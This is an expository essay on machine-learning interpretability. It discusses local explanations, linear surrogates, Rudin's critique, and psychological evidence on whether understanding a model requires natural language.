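A person who knows that the model is linear can work out the whole function from its slopes and one prediction. If they know only that the function is smooth, the slopes at the patient's data point don't rule out any predictions for the other people in a dataset, and the function could change direction right next to that point. Günther and colleagues proved similar results for SHAP scores on decision trees of unlimited depth, and showed that collecting any finite number of additional explanations doesn't help.

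Slopes become informative again if the person also knows a limit on how fast the slopes can change. For the 30-year-old, it would help to know how far the slope of −0.3 holds, but LIME doesn't provide this.

The theorems concern what a person can rule out with certainty. If trained networks rarely turn so abruptly, a slope could still be good evidence about nearby cases. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments to future work. They also accept that local explanations are useful for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. They worry about medical and legal decisions, where people expect to rely on an explanation.

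### One linear model for the whole network

A global surrogate avoids the problem of neighbourhoods by approximating the network over all the data. An analyst runs the network on a dataset and fits a linear model to its predictions instead of the real outcomes.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, proposed a measure of how well this works, called the linearity score:

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(x))}$$

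Here $f$ is the network and $g$ is its best linear imitation. The score is an $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's predictions that $g$ accounts for. A score of 1 means $g$ imitates the network perfectly, and a score of 0 means $g$ does no better than always giving the network's average prediction.

The score depends on the population as well as the network. Across the five ages in the table above, the best straight line accounts for only 36% of the variation in the two-unit network's predictions. Among people aged 60 to 80 with the same BMI, the network is exactly linear, so the score is 1.

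Eshbaugh trained small networks on one invented dataset and three real ones, and compared each with its linear imitation and with an ordinary linear regression. The first three columns of figures below are $R^2$ values against the real outcomes, while the last measures agreement with the network:

| Data | Linear regression | Network | Linear imitation | Linearity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
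| Medical insurance costs | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Strength of concrete | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| California house prices | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The linear model that imitated the insurance network captured 92% of the variation in the network's predictions, but it predicted real costs no better than ordinary regression. Eshbaugh concludes that the part of a network that a linear model misses can be small and still matter a great deal for accuracy.

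Ordinary regression already finds the linear model with the smallest squared error on the data, so a linear imitation of the network can hardly beat it, and any advantage the network has must come from its nonlinearity. If the network's errors are unrelated to the features, the imitation's $R^2$ against the real outcomes should equal the network's $R^2$ times the linearity score. For insurance costs, that gives 0.87 × 0.92 = 0.80, close to the measured 0.78. The imitation is then nearly the same model as an ordinary regression fitted directly to the outcomes.

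Agreement with a network is also no evidence that the network is right, since a linear model can imitate a network's mistakes too.

### Rudin's argument against surrogates

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people usually shouldn't keep a neural network for high-stakes decisions and explain it with a simpler surrogate model. She reasoned that a surrogate that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary, since people could use the surrogate instead. Any other surrogate must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the network 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a person who can't tell which ones has no good reason to trust any of them.

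Rudin adds that even a surrogate with nearly identical outputs may work differently from the original. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect after adjustment for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. When a linear model fits a curved effect of age badly, a feature correlated with age, such as race, can account for part of the error. Rudin prefers to call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

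The point about race is persuasive. The claim that a surrogate must be either wrong or redundant is weaker, because it assumes the surrogate has to stand in for the whole model. The formula 123 − 0.3 × age + 0.6 × BMI is exactly right for every patient on one piece of the two-unit network's board, and the hospital still needs the network for everyone else. The practical difficulty, which Günther and colleagues describe, is that a patient has to know where the piece ends.

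A partial explanation may also be enough for a particular task. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. They showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, ten of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the patches that LIME highlighted, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without LIME, so a second look may explain some of the change, but probably not most of it.

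In another test, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the headers and had nothing to do with religion. On a new collection of religious and atheist websites, its accuracy was only 57%. A version trained without many of these accidental clues scored lower on the posts (89%) but higher on the websites (69%). People with no expertise in machine learning were good at picking the better version from the explanations, whereas anyone who went by accuracy on the posts would have picked the worse one.

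These results are much more encouraging than those of the Airbnb experiment, in which explanations did little to help people choose the better model. This may be because anyone can see that "Posting" is a bad reason to call someone an atheist, while few people know the right coefficient for a second bathroom. A surrogate can help people find faults they would recognise, but finding none in a few explanations is weak evidence that a network is sound.

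### Is there always an equally accurate simple model?

Rudin says that for data with meaningful features, such as age or the number of previous arrests, simple and complex models often do not differ significantly in accuracy after preprocessing. In those cases, following Rudin's advice would not make predictions significantly less accurate. One example is a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. This result shows that courts could do without COMPAS, but it is little evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, as Rudin notes, it would probably be interpretable if its owner published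 it.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect simple models to exist. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and if this set of models is large and varied enough, it probably contains a simple one. Rudin offers this as a theory, and it doesn't guarantee that a given task has a simple model or that anyone can find it.

Images are the hardest case. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages there and that a short formula over pixels would make no sense. The alternative Rudin proposes is also a neural network. It compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities. These networks have come close to the accuracy of the ones they were built from. Their last step is a linear model that a person can read, but a network still calculates each similarity.

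Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tabular datasets. On the 137 datasets with a numerical target, the most accurate methods were explainable boosting machines, which are generalized additive models that can include some interactions between features, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula. Ordinary linear models were among the least accurate. On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no target, explainable boosting machines did slightly better, but most of the other methods, including logistic regression, were hard to tell apart in accuracy.

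The benchmark didn't include ordinary neural networks or other black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy people give up by avoiding them. Billa and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, focused on additive models, as strong evidence that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. On Eshbaugh's three real datasets, the networks beat linear regression by 0.08, 0.26 and 0.22 in $R^2$. But linear regression is a weak baseline for numerical targets, and an additive model might have closed much of the gap. In the benchmark, symbolic regression did relatively worse on larger datasets, probably because its preference for short formulas kept it from using finer patterns that the data could support.

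Rudin could also object that Eshbaugh's regressions used the raw features. Concrete, for example, gains strength quickly at first and then more slowly, so a linear model would probably do better with the logarithm of its age. This is the kind of preprocessing that Rudin has in mind and that Lipton complained about. An engineer can still read the new coefficient, but it now gives the effect of multiplying the age by some factor instead of adding a day.

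## Does understanding a model require putting it into words?

A linear surrogate replaces a network's weights with a handful of coefficients, but coefficients are still numbers. Some people would say that nobody has understood a model until they can explain in plain language what it does. Whether they are right depends on what the words are for, and it is easy to run four claims together:

- People need words to know what a model's inputs are.
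- People need words to understand what the model does with those inputs.
- People need words to tell somebody else what the model does.
- People need words to justify or contest a decision based on the model.

### The formula without its labels

Suppose someone deletes the column headings from the blood pressure data, so that the formula becomes

prediction = 90 + 0.5 × x₁ + 1.0 × x₂

A person who knows nothing about medicine can still calculate 150 from the values 60 and 30. They can see that two units of x₁ count for as much as one unit of x₂, and that 50 and 35, or 40 and 40, also give 150. They know the whole function, which is what Räz means by understanding a model.

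The formula is still simulatable but no longer decomposable, because Lipton's definition of decomposability excludes models with anonymous features. The person can't tell that an x₁ of 300 is impossible, that dieting can't lower x₁, or that a prediction of 150 is a reason to see a doctor.

To know these things, the person has to connect each column with something familiar. Words are the easiest way to do this, but a hospital could instead build a device with two sliders, with a picture of a birthday cake next to one and a picture of a person on bathroom scales next to the other. A word can also fail to make the connection if the person has never come across it.

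The choice of inputs also determines which rules are short. Brian Bloomfield debated this in print with Ivan Bratko and Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence. They discussed Expert-Ease, a program that learned decision trees, and one example was recognising the points on a graph where x equals y. A tree that can only compare x or y with a fixed number cannot express this rule. If both coordinates are whole numbers from 1 to 10, the tree needs a separate branch for each of the ten points on the line. Once somebody adds a yes-or-no feature for "x equals y", it needs only one question. Bratko and Michie replied that no rule can exceed the power of the language available for describing it. Bloomfield answered that adding a feature might only patch the rules, and that an expert would still have to explain why the feature was relevant.

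### Why early researchers wanted plain language

Ryszard Michalski, who developed programs that learn rules from examples, thought their results should be interpretable in natural language. In his 1983 "comprehensibility postulate", quoted by Craven (1996) in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, he wrote that a learning program should produce symbolic descriptions similar to those a human expert might produce after observing the same things. Each component should be comprehensible as a single chunk of information, "directly interpretable in natural language", and the description should combine quantitative and qualitative concepts. According to Duch, Setiono and Zurada (2004), rules of this kind were an explicit goal of early machine learning, though not always a feasible one.

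The blood pressure formula does fairly well by this standard. "Half a unit for each year of age" is a single chunk and easy to say in English. But a doctor would be more likely to describe patients as elderly or overweight, concepts the formula doesn't contain. Michalski wanted programs to find such concepts, and he and Kaufman describe a system that derives high-level concepts from facts and statistics about countries.

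The two-unit network with creases does worse, even though it can be described in words. Its first unit computes a tenth of the patient's age plus a fifth of their BMI, minus nine, or zero if the result is negative. That description is accurate, but the quantity doesn't correspond to anything a doctor thinks about. Since people can read any formula aloud, "interpretable in natural language" must require more than that. The postulate seems to require familiar concepts, and words are a sign that people have them.

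Later work also treated language as optional. Michalski and Wojtusiak asked for results in "human-oriented forms", which could be natural-language descriptions, graphical representations, or both. Craven, who extracted decision trees from neural networks, measured the trees' complexity by counting internal nodes and references to features. Craven also gives good reasons for wanting comprehensible models, such as gaining confidence in a system, making discoveries and devising better features. A clear diagram could serve most of these purposes.

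*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes three criteria for machine learning that Michie proposed in 1988. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also outputs what it has learned in symbolic form. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who has only studied the data.

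A hospital could apply the ultra-strong criterion to the blood pressure formula by giving one group of trainees a stack of patient records and another group the formula, then asking both groups to predict the blood pressure of new patients. Michie's highest standard requires the computer to express what it learned in symbols, but the trainees with the formula would only have to predict better than the other group, without saying anything about the formula.

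### Does it help to have a name for a rule?

Muggleton and colleagues ran two experiments with logic programs, which are sets of rules such as "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of Z and Z is a parent of Y". They defined a program's comprehensibility as how accurately people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly.

In one experiment, researchers translated the grandparent relation into an invented chemistry problem. People couldn't learn the relation from examples alone, but they could apply it correctly once they had the definition that a learning program had found. This is good evidence that an explicit rule can help, but it doesn't show that the rule has to be in English, because the learning program states its definitions in logic.

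The other experiment tested names more directly. The researchers gave 78 cognitive science students a family tree and programs for four relations, each of which they called simply "p". Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" in the rules, while others saw the meaningless labels "q1" and "q2". The students answered seven questions about each program and also tried to give p a meaningful name. These were the average scores out of seven, with the number of students in brackets:

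| Relation | Named it correctly | Named it incorrectly | Gave no name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

Students who found the right name did better on every program. But the students chose the names themselves, so we can't tell whether finding the name helped them understand the rule or the reverse. More able students may also have been better at both.

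Students who gave a wrong name for "grandfather" still answered 5.15 of the seven questions correctly on average. Five of the questions had two possible answers, so guessing would get about 2.5 of those right. Many of these students could evidently use a rule they had misnamed. The wrong names were often close, such as "grandson" for the grandparent relation, so the students probably had part of the idea.

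Some students who saw only meaningless labels described the grandparent rule by saying that X and Y were connected "via an internode". This is a sensible description of the rule, though the students may not have known it was about families. People can therefore describe what a function does without having words for its inputs.

The best sign that names are useful comes from a pilot study with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London. About a third made notes, some of which showed that the students had named the relations before answering the questions, without being told to. The researchers assume that naming the relations made the questions easier. It may well have, since a person who recognises "grandparent" can use what they already know about families instead of continuing to work through the rules.

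A name can also shorten a program. The rules for great-grandparents take eight lines if they mention only fathers and mothers, but three if the program first defines a relation that means "parent". The shorter version made little difference to the students' scores. It helped only when the labels were meaningless and the students answered the questions before naming the program, and that effect was only marginally significant.

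Another of Michie's ideas, the "human window", may be more important than names. According to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), people can understand programs within this window, where there is neither too much to store nor too much to compute. The blood pressure formula is inside it. A table of the formula's predictions for every whole-number age from 20 to 80 and BMI from 18 to 40 would require no calculation, but it would have 1,403 entries to store, and writing each one as a sentence would not reduce that number.

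### Grasping a model without sentences

Philosophers of science's main proposals about what it takes to understand a theory don't mention words. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2003) argue that whether a theory is intelligible depends on the context and can change over time. Their criterion is that scientists can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing exact calculations, so which theories meet it depends on the scientists' skills. De Regt developed the criterion further in the book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*.

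Räz applies this criterion to machine-learned models. A person who has grasped the blood pressure formula expects a heavy 60-year-old to get a higher prediction than a slim 30-year-old before doing any arithmetic. Whether the formula is intelligible depends on who is reading it, since a statistician might see this straight away from the formula, while a nurse might need a graph.

*Scientific understanding* (de Regt, 2015) defines understanding a phenomenon as being able to predict its behaviour using an intelligible theory. The theory doesn't have to be true, so scientists can gain understanding from idealised models. This account is more controversial for understanding patients than for understanding the formula.

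Räz also draws on Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's (2015) proposal that people grasp a representation to the extent that they can reason about it, manipulate it, or use it to work out what would happen if something were different. A patient could do this with the two sliders. They might move the age slider up by ten years, see the prediction rise by 5, and then lower the BMI slider by five to bring it back down. If they can set the BMI slider correctly before looking at the prediction, they have worked out the consequence of a change, possibly without forming a sentence.

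Moving the sliders isn't enough, though. If the device contained the two-unit network, a patient with a BMI of 25 could move the age slider from 20 to 30, see the prediction fall, and not know that it starts to rise after 40. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's proposal is convincing only if the person can also reason about changes they haven't tried.

Räz's own addition is that people can grasp a function through its mathematical form. Räz's example is a method called multivariate adaptive regression splines, which adds up terms that are zero on one side of a threshold, along with products of such terms. Here is a small model of this kind, with invented numbers:

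120 + 0.6 × max(0, age − 40) + 0.8 × max(0, BMI − 25) + 0.05 × max(0, age − 40) × max(0, BMI − 25)

A real model might have dozens of terms, and it can be hard to read because the fitting procedure adds them in whatever order reduces the error most. Räz points out that an analyst can sort the terms into those that involve only age, only BMI, or both. The analyst can then see which features interact and plot each group separately. In the small model, each unit of BMI above 25 adds 0.8 to the prediction for anyone aged 40 or under, but 1.8 for a 60-year-old.

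Sorting the terms doesn't change any predictions or add any words, but it makes the function easier to understand. Similarly, the toy network and the blood pressure formula compute the same function, but only one of them is easy to read.

The philosopher Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton, who wrote about interpretability) went further in his 2009 chapter "Understanding without Explanation". He argued that understanding consists of the benefits that explanations usually provide, such as knowledge of causes, and that people can get these benefits in other ways. For example, someone might see in a planetarium why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, but be unable to state the explanation afterwards.

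This argument depends on what counts as an explanation. If the planetarium's moving display is itself an explanation, then the visitor had one, and they still understood it without putting it into words. But we can't tell from the example whether the visitor was silently talking to themselves while watching, which is a question for psychologists and neuroscientists.

### Are graphs and equations a kind of language?

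De Regt and Dieks's word "qualitative" might seem to bring language back in, since "older patients get higher predictions" is both qualitative and a sentence. But the word only rules out exact calculation. Suppose a person sees a graph of the formula and three cards, each with a patient's age and BMI:

| Age | BMI | Prediction (hidden from the person) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | 130 |
| 45 | 35 | 147.5 |
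| 60 | 30 | 150 |

"Qualitative" and "verbal" mean different things. Someone who puts the cards in the right order by looking at the graph has anticipated a qualitative consequence and given the answer without words. The phrase "ninety plus half the patient's age plus their BMI" is verbal, but it is as exact as the formula.

Equations are a harder case because they have symbols and rules for combining them, which makes them a language in a broad sense. In that sense, anyone who understands a model by reading its formula has used language. But this makes the claim that understanding requires language much less interesting, because nobody doubts that a person needs some way to represent a model. A file that lists a billion weights also consists of symbols, so being written in a language is not enough to make a model understandable.

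Craven uses "symbolic" more narrowly, for models with a logic-like form, such as decision trees and rules. Craven contrasts these with models that consist of a graph and a set of numbers, such as neural networks, but adds that some of those can also be quite comprehensible. In a Bayesian network, for example, each node usually stands for a specific feature and each link for a known dependency between features. Having parts that correspond to things people recognise seems to matter more than having a logic-like form.

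If "language" means a natural language such as English, the claim that understanding requires language is interesting but probably false. A person can use a graph, a pair of sliders or the formula itself to predict the formula's output, work out the effect of a change and recognise the formula's overall shape. Natural language is another way to represent the formula, and often a very convenient one.

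A description in words needs interpreting, just as a number does. To understand a coefficient of 0.5 for age, a reader has to know the units and what stays fixed. To understand "age raises the prediction moderately", a reader has to know those things and also how much "moderately" is.

*An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* argues that getting from an explanation to understanding is a cognitive achievement in its own right. This is why schools test children's comprehension of texts they have just read. Muggleton and colleagues modelled their questions about logic programs on such tests.

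Most people have had much more practice with sentences than with equations, so they will often get more from a sentence. This advantage comes from the reader's skills, as de Regt and Dieks would expect, and may be smaller or even reversed for a statistician. Length also limits the advantage. In the KDnuggets essay, Zachary Lipton observed that people sometimes build complex models precisely to express hypotheses they couldn't have specified concisely. A short sentence about such a model is bound to leave most of it out.

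### Telling somebody else

A person can understand a model without being able to put it into words, as may have happened to some people in the experiment with peaks and valleys.

For Räz, grasp of a model must be something people can teach, learn and check in one another, so a mere feeling of understanding doesn't count. People can do this without words. A nurse could teach a colleague the formula by moving the sliders, then check what they had learned by covering the display and asking them to point to the next prediction on a scale. Teaching it over the telephone without words would be very hard, but the nurse could convey the whole model in a few seconds by saying "ninety plus half the age plus the BMI".

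Words also let people pass on more than a model's output. Zachary Lipton compares a model to an adviser whose student asks where to submit a paper. If the adviser just names a conference, the student can't combine the adviser's knowledge with their own. Similarly, a doctor who hears only that the prediction is 150 can either accept or ignore it. If the doctor also hears that the formula used an age of 60 and a BMI of 30, they may remember that the patient has since lost weight and realise that the prediction should be lower.

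This works only if the doctor knows what the numbers refer to. The English sentence "The value of x₂ was 30" would be useless to someone who didn't know what x₂ was.

### Contesting a decision

Imagine an insurer charges more to anyone whose predicted blood pressure is 145 or above. A 60-year-old customer weighs 87 kilograms, and the insurer's records give their height as 1.70 metres. Their BMI is therefore about 30 and their predicted blood pressure about 150, so the insurer charges them more.

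A customer told only that they are "high risk" has little to argue with, but if the insurer says it used an age of 60, a weight of 87 kilograms and a height of 1.70 metres, the customer can check each figure. If they are actually 1.90 metres tall, their BMI is about 24 and their prediction about 144, so the insurer should drop the charge.

Zachary Lipton discussed this kind of case in connection with new European Union rules under which people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions. Lipton argued that a useful explanation here must give clear reasoning based on falsifiable propositions, and must offer people a natural way to challenge those propositions and get the decision changed if they are false. The insurer's list of measurements meets the first requirement, and recalculating the prediction meets the second.

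The case for words is strongest when a customer wants to contest a charge. They can understand the insurer's formula by playing with sliders, but to contest the charge they have to point to something the insurer has asserted and say it is false. A graph can help them only once somebody has said what it is supposed to show. The assertion doesn't have to be a full sentence ("height = 1.70 m" is enough), but it needs a label, because nobody can check "x₂ = 30" without knowing what x₂ stands for.

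The customer might also object to the formula rather than the measurements, asking why BMI should affect the charge at all. The insurer could reply that BMI makes the predictions more accurate. Bloomfield's argument suggests that this isn't enough, because a feature can improve a set of rules without any deeper justification. An expert would have to explain why BMI is relevant, and it is hard to see how they could do that with sliders.

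Even a clear, falsifiable reason is useful only if the decision depended on it. Zachary Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions in a game and another learned to produce explanations like those of human players. The explanations could be plausible without accurately describing how the first model made its choices. If an insurer explained its charges this way, a customer might prove that the stated reason was false and find that correcting it did not change the prediction.

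## What do experiments on human thinking show about numbers and language?

We can't tell by watching someone predict a patient's blood pressure from a graph whether they are silently using words. Psychologists have therefore studied people who lack the relevant words, such as people who lost language after brain damage and speakers of languages with few names for numbers. Although these studies don't involve trained models, they are relevant because reading a linear model requires handling exact quantities and seeing how one quantity depends on others.

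### Arithmetic after the loss of language

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men whose aphasia had destroyed most of their grammar. When the men heard "The man killed the lion," they did no better than chance at choosing which of two pictures showed the man doing the killing. The researchers then gave them arithmetic problems in digits and allowed pencil and paper but no calculator.

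| Correct answers | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences (guessing gives 50) | 49 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Addition | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Subtraction | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Multiplication | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Division | 19 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Fractions | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Problems with brackets | 45 of 64 | 52 of 64 | 43 of 64 |

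Some of the problems had the same structure as the sentences the men couldn't understand. "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man" contain the same words in a different order, just as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers. In a separate test with pairs like this, the men got 112 of 120 subtractions right. Brackets also require attention to structure, because 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6 but someone who ignores the brackets will get 24. The men made 52 mistakes on the bracket problems, and only seven came from working straight from left to right.

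The men were probably not translating the digits into words. When S.O. had to label a quantity, he wrote the right number word 14% of the time and the right digits every time. Varley and colleagues point out that calculating in words would have caused far more errors than he and S.A. made.

The men had not lost language completely. All three could match single words to pictures, and S.O. could usually tell whether a written sentence was grammatical. They had also learned arithmetic long before they became ill. Varley and colleagues accept that number words and grammar may help children learn mathematics. They claim only that adults who have already learned mathematics can do it without number words and grammar.

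Many people with aphasia have trouble with numbers. In *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia*, some participants did well on most tests of reading, writing and counting numbers, while two were severely impaired. The review *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* describes a study that compared 14 people who had a progressive language disorder with 28 healthy people. Those with the disorder were more impaired at calculation than at recognizing numbers, and the groups still differed overall after the researchers allowed for language ability.

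These cases don't contradict the results from the three men. Brain damage can easily impair two abilities that rely on neighbouring areas, so losing both is weak evidence that one depends on the other. But even one person who can calculate and can't understand a simple sentence is good evidence that calculation doesn't require understanding sentences. Three patients are too few to show how common this is.

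Recalling memorised facts may depend on language more than reasoning does. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* mentions a patient with aphasia and a poor memory for words who was very bad at recalling arithmetic facts but excellent at deriving them from other facts. Such a person might not remember that 6 × 7 is 42, but could work it out by adding 6 to 6 × 6.

Simulating the blood pressure formula only requires calculating 90 + 0.5 × 60 + 1.0 × 30 = 150, which a person with S.A.'s abilities could presumably do. The researchers didn't test whether the men could look at a formula and predict how changing one of its numbers would change the result. The study is therefore better evidence about simulatability than about grasping a function as a whole.

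### What the brain does during mathematics

Brain imaging lets researchers study people whose language is intact. In *Origins of the Brain Networks for Advanced Mathematics in Expert Mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned 15 mathematicians and 15 other people of similar academic standing while they judged spoken statements. When the mathematicians thought about advanced mathematics, the active regions included ones that people use for simple numbers, but not the usual language areas. The mathematicians must have used language to take in the spoken statements, so the result concerns the thinking that came afterwards.

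*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) combines findings like these with the evidence from aphasia. It focuses on a set of brain areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond to speech, writing and sign language and are sensitive to both grammar and word meanings. These areas respond little when people do mathematics, reason logically or read computer code. According to the paper, researchers have yet to find any form of adult thinking that requires words or grammar.

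They also discuss the reverse pattern. People with some genetic conditions have an intellectual disability but nearly typical language, and some people with brain damage speak normally but have difficulty reasoning. If people can speak fluently despite difficulty reasoning, a person who describes a model fluently may still be unable to work out what it will do.

Fedorenko and colleagues accept that words compress information well. A person who sees nine dots can remember "nine" instead of the whole picture. But the person could also remember the digit 9, and Fedorenko and colleagues don't count digits as language. By language they mean the ability to produce and understand meaningful sequences of words. Their conclusion therefore addresses whether people need English or another natural language to understand a formula, not whether they need symbols of some kind.

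In a published reply, *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull (2024) complains that the original paper never defines "language", "thought" or "communication". This is a little unfair, because the paper gives short working definitions of the first two. Much of the disagreement is about the word "language", which Watumull uses far more broadly, to mean a system in the mind that builds complex structures by combining simpler ones. He counts logic as part of it. If language includes logic, then all reasoning about a formula uses language, and no patient who reasons well could be a counterexample.

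Watumull also argues that people often discover what they think by putting it into words. The philosopher Guy Dove made a milder version of this point to The New York Times (2024), saying that Fedorenko's group had gone too far because people may rehearse conversations when they think about something as complex as democracy. But Dove agreed that people can think without language. An analyst might notice a strange coefficient only while explaining a model to a colleague. That would be a good reason to explain models aloud, but it wouldn't show that people can't understand them silently.

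Drijvers, Small and Skipper raise another objection in a letter about a related review by Fedorenko and others. They argue that language is widely distributed in the brain and that the regions involved vary with context. If they are right, a person could be using language even while the standard language areas are inactive. This weakens the evidence from imaging much more than the evidence from aphasia, which concerns what people can do rather than which parts of their brains are active.

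A brain region can also be active during a task without being necessary for it. Earlier imaging studies had linked multiplication to the angular gyrus, a region near the back of the brain that people also use for language. But S.A. and P.R. multiplied well despite extensive damage to it, and S.O., whose angular gyrus was intact, had the most trouble with multiplication.

People may still think in something like a code. *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* reports that many of the brain areas that respond to the complexity of a sound pattern are also active during calculation. The researchers suggest that the brain has several internal "languages" for different kinds of structure. Such a language would be a natural way for someone to represent a formula without saying it to themselves, though the participants in this study heard sound patterns,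 not formulas.

### Exact numbers and the words for them

Approximate number is the sense that one collection is larger than another. Its accuracy depends on the ratio between their sizes, so most people can tell 10 dots from 20 at a glance but not 19 from 20. Researchers think humans share this sense with many other animals, along with the ability to recognise sets of up to about three. Exact number is the knowledge that a set has, for example, 19 members and not 20.

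Approximate and exact knowledge of quantity are both useful to someone reading a model. An approximate sense is enough to see that older patients get higher predictions, but a customer contesting an insurer's charge needs to know whether the prediction is 144 or 145.

Some evidence suggests that exact arithmetic is more closely tied to words than approximate arithmetic is. In *Sources of Mathematical Thinking*, Dehaene, Spelke and colleagues (1999) taught Russian-English bilinguals new sums in only one of their two languages. When the task required exact answers, people were later slower in the language they hadn't trained in. When they only had to choose the closer of two approximate answers, the language made no difference.

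One explanation is that people remembered the exact sums as phrases, much as children memorise multiplication tables. This shows only that words are one way to store an exact result. S.A. took 115 seconds on the 2, 5 and 10 times tables, and 508 seconds on the 13, 15 and 18 times tables, which he had never memorised. Varley and colleagues suggest that he and the other two men may have stored familiar results as digits.

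The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have words for "roughly one", "roughly two" and "many". In 2004, Gordon reported that they couldn't match quantities above three exactly, even in tasks that required no speech. Frank and colleagues later found that this depended on the task. According to *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition*, the Pirahã succeeded on several exact tasks but had trouble with larger sets and with sets they had to remember. A person can match visible objects by putting one new object next to each, but once the objects are hidden, the person has to remember how many there were, and the word "many" doesn't specify an exact number.

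da Silva Sinha, Kamaiura Sabino and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, summarise similar work with the Mundurukú. Their language has expressions for numbers up to five, but speakers seem to use them approximately. Mundurukú speakers did better than chance at comparing quantities approximately, but their performance on exact tasks declined as the numbers grew.

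These peoples also differ from the usual comparison groups in their schooling and in how often they need exact numbers, so language may not explain the results. A study of the Tsimane' of Bolivia partly avoids this problem by comparing people who speak the same language. Some could count only to about 20, while others could reach 40 or more. Both groups did fairly well on simple matching tasks. On harder ones, people who could count only to about 20 seemed to approximate quantities above the highest number they could count to. Even within one community, though, people who count higher may have had more practice with numbers generally.

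Evidence about a people's number vocabulary can be unreliable. According to an earlier description, the Awetý, another people of the Brazilian Amazon, had only five or ten number terms, but da Silva Sinha and colleagues found a shared system of 20. They gave 12 Awetý speakers and 12 speakers of Brazilian Portuguese tasks that required no speech, such as laying out one wooden block for each knock they had just heard. The two groups performed similarly up to 20. This is consistent with number words being helpful, but it doesn't test what happens without them, because the Awetý have words for every number in the tasks.

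Children in northern Australia provide better evidence that people can work with exact numbers without having words for them. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reports that children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, which have no words for high exact numbers, did as well on exact number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne. They mostly relied on where objects were, a strategy rarely used by the Melbourne children, who relied on language.

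The studies fit the view that number words are a tool for keeping track of exact quantities, especially from memory, but that people sometimes have other tools. A doctor with a formula on paper can see the exact quantities as digits and has much less to remember, so words may help less than they would if the doctor were working without the paper.

### Rules that people can use but not state

Doing arithmetic without words is different from learning a rule without being able to state it. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied the second of these by having people manage a simulated sugar factory. On each turn, the person chose the number of workers and saw how much sugar the factory produced. The hidden rule was linear, apart from a small random error:

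new output = 2 × workers − previous output

Workers are counted in hundreds and output in thousands of tons. Suppose the target is 9 and the last output was 5. Choosing 7 workers' units gives 2 × 7 − 5 = 9, which meets the target. But if the manager keeps the same number of workers, the next output is 2 × 7 − 9 = 5, and output will alternate between 9 and 5 until the manager changes that number.

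Practice made people better at running the factory but no better at answering written questions about it. Instructions improved their answers, but improved their control of the factory only when they also had to talk through their decisions.

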